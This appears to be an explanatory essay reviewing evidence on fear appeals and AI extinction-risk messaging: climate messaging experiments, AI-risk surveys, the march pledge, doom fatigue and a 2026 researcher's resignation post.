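For AI, political action may be the only protective step most people can take. In *A future worth fighting for*, De Simone describes an April rally of close to 100 people at the US Capitol, held by PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for an international treaty to pause AI development. The group held the rally alongside a conference at which dozens of advocates from 18 states met their members of Congress. Like those meetings, the rally seems better classified as danger control than as a way of avoiding the subject.

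A better test is whether an action could plausibly make the harm less likely if enough people took it, and whether people take it for that reason. Knowing that protesters are angry doesn't answer either question. Researchers could ask them what they expect to change and check whether they also write letters or attend meetings. Someone who marches only to relieve their dread, and doesn't care whether the march achieves anything, is closer to fear control.

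Intention alone would be too loose a criterion. Transformer suggests that a radicalised young man who expects AI to kill everyone might see burning down a chief executive's house as the lesser evil. He would be trying to reduce the danger, but arson might not reduce it, and an action that did could still be wrong.

### Collective efficacy and the climate evidence

Witte's two efficacy beliefs leave out what other people will do. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term collective efficacy for a group's belief that it can achieve a result by acting together. According to *Evaluating the usefulness of Protection Motivation Theory for predicting climate change mitigation* (Frantz, Bushkin and O'Keefe, 2024), Bandura argued that people unite only if they can see that the action works, that individuals can take it, and that most others are likely to join in.

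Researchers measure the idea inconsistently. Bhargav and Thaker (2026), in *Shifting the Dial*, point out that some ask whether a group could succeed and others ask whether its members will act. The answers can differ for AI, because a person may be sure that governments could agree on a treaty and equally sure that they won't.

Climate change is the best-studied danger that nobody can avert alone. Surveys often link collective efficacy to willingness to act on climate change, but the link is sometimes weak, and messages rarely increase collective efficacy. In seven online experiments with 3,761 American adults, Frantz and colleagues asked about threat and efficacy for "people in general" as well as for the participants themselves. The added questions only modestly improved predictions of what participants intended to do, and the messages tested seldom changed perceived threat or efficacy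 reliably. In a study of 731 people, Bhargav and Thaker gave Indian students a news story containing efficacy information. They found no increase in collective efficacy, although students who already had more of it were more willing to take political action.

*Powerful Feelings*, a dissertation that extends Witte's model to collective action on climate change, also found that most messages did not change people's perceptions. People were most likely to take political action if they thought government climate policy would work and identified with others who wanted action. Expecting others to take part made no difference, which is evidence against Bandura's third condition.

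Marchand and Diallo tested Witte's predictions directly by varying collective threat and efficacy. They showed 143 students, nearly all from Quebec, one of three posters about flooding and global warming. The low-threat poster showed flooded huts in Bangladesh and explained why people should switch off idle computers, noting that devices on standby in Canada use as much electricity as 300,000 households. The other two posters showed flooded houses in Quebec. One gave the same explanation, and the other only told people to switch off their devices.

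The poster with high threat and high efficacy produced the strongest intentions. The poster with high threat and low efficacy produced no more avoidance or reactance than the others, so the experiment supports the weak efficacy hypothesis better than the strong one. The study was small, and it had no poster low in both threat and efficacy, so it could not show whether the two interact. Switching off a computer is also a household habit that saves money, and is much easier to recommend than a campaign for a treaty.

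In a far larger experiment, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 interventions or a control text. The "doom and gloom" intervention, a message about the consequences of climate change, increased willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other. It also reduced tree planting. Participants could have trees planted by searching up to eight pages of numbers for particular combinations, and the researchers paid for one real tree per completed page. Among people who doubted climate change or were unsure about it, the message also appeared to lower support for climate policy.

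The drop in tree planting looks like fear control, but it could have other causes. Writing a letter to a future generation and an appeal to work together also reduced planting, and neither is a message of doom. The interventions that reduced planting were the ones that took longest, so participants may have had less time left to plant. After Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, some interventions still reduced planting, but five others, which did not include the doom message, now increased it.

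Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, gave 3,055 of the same participants, in six countries, a task in which working took no longer than resting. In each round, participants chose between resting for ten seconds and spending that time clicking boxes to earn money for a climate charity or a food charity. The doom message made them about 3% more likely to work for the climate, relative to food. This complicates the idea that gloomy messages reduce effort. But the measure compares work for the two charities, so people may have worked less for food rather than more for the climate, and the effect did not appear in the researchers' statistical model of motivation.

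The most encouraging result comes from Goldwert and colleagues, who tested 17 interventions on 31,324 Americans. One of the most effective described how the Sunrise Movement, a group of young activists, had helped pass a major US climate law, and told people that taking action would make them happier and connect them with others. It raised public advocacy, such as joining a climate group or committing to attend a march, by 10 percentage points (d = 0.30), and political advocacy by 6 points (d = 0.16). Follow-up studies suggested that efficacy and good feelings both contributed.

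An intervention that paired threat with injustice and efficacy did less well. It differed from the most effective one in too many ways to show that the threat made it weaker. Americans have also been hearing about the dangers of climate change for decades, so they may need a reminder less than people who are new to AI risk. Only a quarter of participants answered a survey two weeks later, too few to show whether any of the effects lasted. AI campaigners lack a success like the climate law to cite. The precedents on the book's campaign page are limits on very large nuclear warheads and on some of the most dangerous bioweapons.

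### A statement and a march

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed it. Yudkowsky and Soares ask for much more. They are campaigning for a treaty banning superintelligence, and they invite readers to pledge to march in Washington for one.

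| Perception | 2023 statement | Yudkowsky and Soares's campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Yes: extinction | Yes: everyone on Earth dies |
| Susceptibility | Barely: no probability or date | Yes: certain death if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods |
| Response efficacy | No: names no measure | Partly: a treaty, with precedents but no estimate of its chances |
| Self-efficacy | No: gives readers nothing to do | Yes: an online pledge to march |

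The statement is barely a fear appeal, because it recommends no action to the reader. Its vagueness let people sign it even if they disagreed about remedies. CAIS's *Take Action on AI* now partly makes up for the missing recommendation with a two-step tool for writing to federal and state representatives.

The campaign covers more of Witte's list, but even sympathisers can reject its stark claim about susceptibility. In a LessWrong discussion, *Conditional kickstarter for the Don’t Build It march*, one sympathiser saw a decent chance of joining the march but rejected the organisers' statement that everyone will die. The campaign is also weakest on response efficacy, the kind of efficacy information that made the clearest difference in Bigsby and Albarracín's meta-analysis.

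The pledge cleverly addresses doubts about whether others will join in. It takes effect only if 100,000 people sign, so nobody risks marching in a tiny crowd. But the page also displays the running total, which was 1,056 in May 2026, and a reader who sees it may well conclude that the march will never happen.

### Whether an honest communicator can offer efficacy

Witte's advice is hard to follow for anyone who thinks the remedies will probably fail. ControlAI tells readers, "We can prevent extinction if we act now." A communicator who doubts this cannot honestly repeat it, even though messages of efficacy make warnings more persuasive.

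In a related argument about the threat, Soares says that campaigners who fear extinction should say so, though some people advise them to talk about deepfakes or job losses because these sound more respectable. He thinks audiences are good at detecting dishonesty, and that arguments a speaker considers secondary tend to come across as slightly off. He adds that elected officials have responded better to frank conversations about superintelligence, though this is his own experience rather than a controlled comparison. His point about dishonesty applies equally to campaigners who claim more confidence in a remedy than they have.

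Witte tells risk managers to admit when the true risk is unknown, even though this is likely to make the threat seem greater, and to offer specific steps that reduce it. Her example is HIV, when people were unsure of all the ways it could spread but knew several effective precautions. AI campaigners have no precaution as well proven as condoms are against HIV.

Campaigners can still describe accurately what an action would change and how likely it is to succeed. They could explain that an email takes three minutes and will almost certainly change nothing by itself, that a treaty could work if the major powers signed and enforced it, and that they think this unlikely but worth attempting because so much is at stake. The chances also depend partly on how many people act, so a conditional claim can be more accurate than a flat prediction. The organisers of the march pledge, for example, promise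 to schedule a march if 100,000 people sign, without predicting that this many will.

This candour may persuade fewer people than a confident promise would. None of the climate experiments described here tested a message that gave a low but honest estimate of success. The closest evidence is Bigsby and Albarracín's finding that fear appeals had a small positive effect even when they cast doubt on the remedy, though those messages mostly concerned health.

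## Experiments on AI-risk messages and the evidence for doom fatigue

Only a few researchers have tested AI warnings on the public, and most of them measured beliefs right after a single message. None set out to test Witte's model, but one early experiment comes close to doing so.

### An early experiment with fear and hope

An Oxford student who signs her online summary as Johanna ran the experiment for her master's dissertation. She took several questions from 2023 polls, so the study is among the earliest research done after ChatGPT's release.

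Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or one of three articles. All three articles explained that future AI might cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. The fear article covered only these risks, the hope article highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope. Only the hope and mixed articles contained some of what Witte calls efficacy information.

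The fear article raised perceived risk the most. Of its readers, 9% rated the existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, and they were a third as likely as the control group to rate the risk as extremely low. But readers found the article less credible, which offset part of its effect.

All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no significant difference among them. Support was higher among readers who thought regulation would work and among those who felt more fear. The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Fearful readers were more likely to support the pause. Hopeful readers were less likely to, perhaps because they thought other people already had the problem under control. The fear and hope articles slightly increased readers' intention to read or talk about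 AI risk in the next six months.

People who read the fear article were more willing to act than the control group, whereas the strong efficacy hypothesis implies they should have been less willing. The evidence for the weak hypothesis is only slightly better. People who believed that regulation would work were more likely to support it, but adding hopeful material to the warning did not significantly increase support.

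Johanna asks readers to interpret the results cautiously, because she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and struggled to choose the right statistical analysis. A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies public awareness of these risks, pointed out that the study used only one article for each emotion. Something else about an article could therefore explain its effect. Johanna also did not randomly assign beliefs about regulation, so people may have rated regulation as more effective because they already favoured it.

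### How far one warning changes beliefs

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views, and found little effect. To check that reading could change views in one sitting at all, they also gave some Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and other serious harms. They analysed the answers of the 97 who passed a reading test.

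These readers came away with a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for the change in views of AI's social effect and 37 for the change in confidence in safety testing, meaning the data were that many times more probable if views had changed than if they had not. The result for fear of losing control over AI was inconclusive.

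Confidence in safety testing is a kind of response efficacy, so by Witte's account a warning that reduces it could push people towards fear control. The warning could also persuade people that AI needs stronger measures than testing, but Hou and colleagues did not ask about this. They also compared the Doomsday readers' answers only with the same readers' earlier answers, and they used different questions about testing before and after, which could explain some of the drop. The result for AI's effect on society is more reliable because that question stayed the same.

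In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then answered counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin and questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after the event. Of about 180 people, 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

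The median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median answer moved from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. People new to the subject changed their answers most (the table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it before).

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
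|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Few people reacted against the message, but this audience had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, without the assumption that companies would be unimpeded, gave a median of 5%. Some attendees may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the study's two authors. The survey did not cover what people intended to do.

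Milder messages about AI have had smaller effects. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) had 862 Germans read an article about a medical chatbot. The article emphasised either progress or risk. The progress version raised trust in AI by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale when the article described the chatbot neutrally. The difference almost disappeared when the article described the chatbot as warm or as precise.

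In a second experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages that emphasised either progress or risk, then used a chatbot to learn about another topic. The emphasis had no direct effect on their trust in the chatbot, but the risk version made them more afraid than the progress version, and this fear slightly lowered trust. Neither experiment's article concerned a catastrophe or asked readers to prevent one, so these experiments are weak evidence about fear appeals.

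### Extinction compared with jobs and children

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk did relatively well among 18- to 24-year-olds, but still ranked fourth of the six themes.

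Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate to dangers they have never experienced. The first explanation resembles defensive avoidance, but the researchers admit that they have no direct evidence that it applies to AI. People may equally have rejected the extinction messages because they didn't believe them.

The method also ranks messages against each other, so a message can come last and still persuade people. Johanna's fear article, which appeared alone, increased support for regulation. Choosing a message as compelling is also much easier than signing a petition or calling a representative. The researchers, who work for campaigning and policy organisations, recommend building public pressure around nearer harms in the hope that the resulting rules will also reduce catastrophic risks.

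Their focus groups suggest a difficulty with this strategy, because people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Retraining is danger control by Witte's definition, but it does nothing to regulate AI. *The As-If Machine* (2026) raises a similar concern in testing personalised AI-written scenarios as a way to make distant policy risks feel close. It cites earlier research suggesting that stories focused too narrowly on individual cases may not change people's attitudes to the wider system.

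### Whether warnings distract or advertise

Some critics think warnings of extinction do harm even when people believe them. A *Nature* editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar* called such narratives "fearmongering" and asked people to discuss AI's present risks instead. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a UK House of Lords committee said apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers. It also includes the criticism that talk of existential risk draws more investment into the digital economy. Some also suspect that these warnings are a form of advertising, because a company that says its product could end the world is implying that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

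*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested the first criticism with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant saw either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions about one topic: AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The existential-risk headlines raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

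Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who saw the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily be due to chance. This is good evidence that such headlines don't make readers forget about bias or misinformation. But editors have limited space and legislators have limited time, so extinction could still crowd out other subjects in news coverage and legislatures.

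The advertising criticism has been tested less. Readers of Hou and colleagues' Doomsday packet came to think worse of AI, so the packet was poor advertising to the public, though investors might react differently. A warning could still be less effective if readers take it for marketing and respond with reactance. In a five-country survey described by Trippenbach and colleagues, 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. Researchers could test whether such distrust matters by attributing the same warning to a chief executive, an academic and an employee who had resigned.

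### Doom fatigue and fear control

Doom fatigue is weariness with a subject, and avoidance of it, after repeated warnings of catastrophe. It can look like fear control, since people turn away in both cases, but the causes differ. Witte's model describes how someone reacts to a message, including the first one they see. Fatigue builds up through repetition and can affect people who are no longer frightened or who know exactly what to do.

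The two problems also need different remedies. Efficacy information should regain the attention of people who turn away because they feel helpless. For people who are tired of the subject, another message may only add to the repetition, even if its advice is better, so campaigners might do better to send fewer messages or wait until they have something new to report.

In research on health campaigns, people who are more tired of health messages tend to show more reactance and more distrust of health information from the government. This association doesn't establish which comes first, since people who distrust the government may tire of its messages sooner. News avoidance is a looser comparison. Some people avoid the news because there is too much of it, which is clearly fatigue, but others avoid it because it upsets them or leaves them feeling powerless, which may not be.

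None of the AI experiments described here measured fatigue or showed people repeated warnings over weeks or months. At Harvard, people who already knew the arguments changed their estimates less than newcomers did. But they had come to hear the arguments again, so familiarity explains the difference better than fatigue does.

Opinion polls offer only indirect evidence about doom fatigue. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which concern about losing control of AI held steady at around 60%. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025. These figures suggest that people have not stopped worrying about AI, but a person can stay worried and still stop reading about it. In a British survey by King's College London, 48% said they would rather avoid AI-based technologies, but this may simply be a precaution rather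 than a sign of doom fatigue.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that the companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon's post had 104 million views by the next day, according to Hopkins (2026) in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*.

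Coxon opens by stressing the threat and blaming the companies, without asking the reader to do anything. Hubinger's reply made it harder to assume that Anthropic had the problem under control. By Witte's account, readers who believed both men and saw no other remedy would probably avoid the subject.

The number of views seems inconsistent with a public too weary to look at another warning. But one person can account for several views, and a post can appear on a screen without anyone reading it. This warning also came from an insider, and a senior colleague endorsed it, so it may have attracted people who ignore more routine ones. Attention on a single day can't show whether interest lasted or anyone acted. Groups that provide tools for writing to lawmakers could help answer this by publishing how many messages people sent before and after the post.

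### Why concern may not lead to action

A year before Coxon's post, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 American adults and found that 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity at some point. Yet no mass movement had followed. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem, and very few searched online for "AI extinction". This could be because people feel helpless, as Witte's model suggests, but there are at least three other explanations.

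The first is that many people don't firmly believe the prediction. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, only 20% called it very likely, and 34% called it somewhat likely. 61% also thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so at least 14% considered both predictions likely. Both could be true, since a less intelligent system could still be deadly, but some people probably answered quickly and with little thought.

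Other questions have produced lower figures. In an earlier YouGov poll of 20,810 adults, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. When YouGov asked about "a technology" rather than AI, 41% were concerned. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated existential risks as less likely than immediate harms.

People may also see the danger as remote from their own lives. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 47% expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on humanity, but only 32% expected this for themselves. In a survey of 2,519 American adults by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 48.6% thought AI very or extremely risky for society, and 34.7% thought so for the average American. Extinction would affect individuals as much as society, so many of these people were probably thinking of other harms or of a distant future. But the focus groups on jobs showed that personal relevance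 is not enough to produce political action.

There is less evidence for helplessness. People in Trippenbach and colleagues' research described AI and technological change as something that happens to them, and Johanna found more support for regulation among those who thought it would work. But none of these polls or experiments measured both how capable people felt and whether they avoided the subject, and testing Witte's explanation would require both measurements.

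Finally, people may do nothing because nobody has asked them to do anything. Pollsters don't ask people to sign petitions, and most news stories about AI risk don't tell readers how to contact a lawmaker. This is easy to confuse with helplessness but more hopeful, because a person who has never heard of a useful action may take one when it is offered. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving everyone the same warning, giving some people a way to contact a lawmaker and others evidence that such contact works, and then counting how many in each group write.
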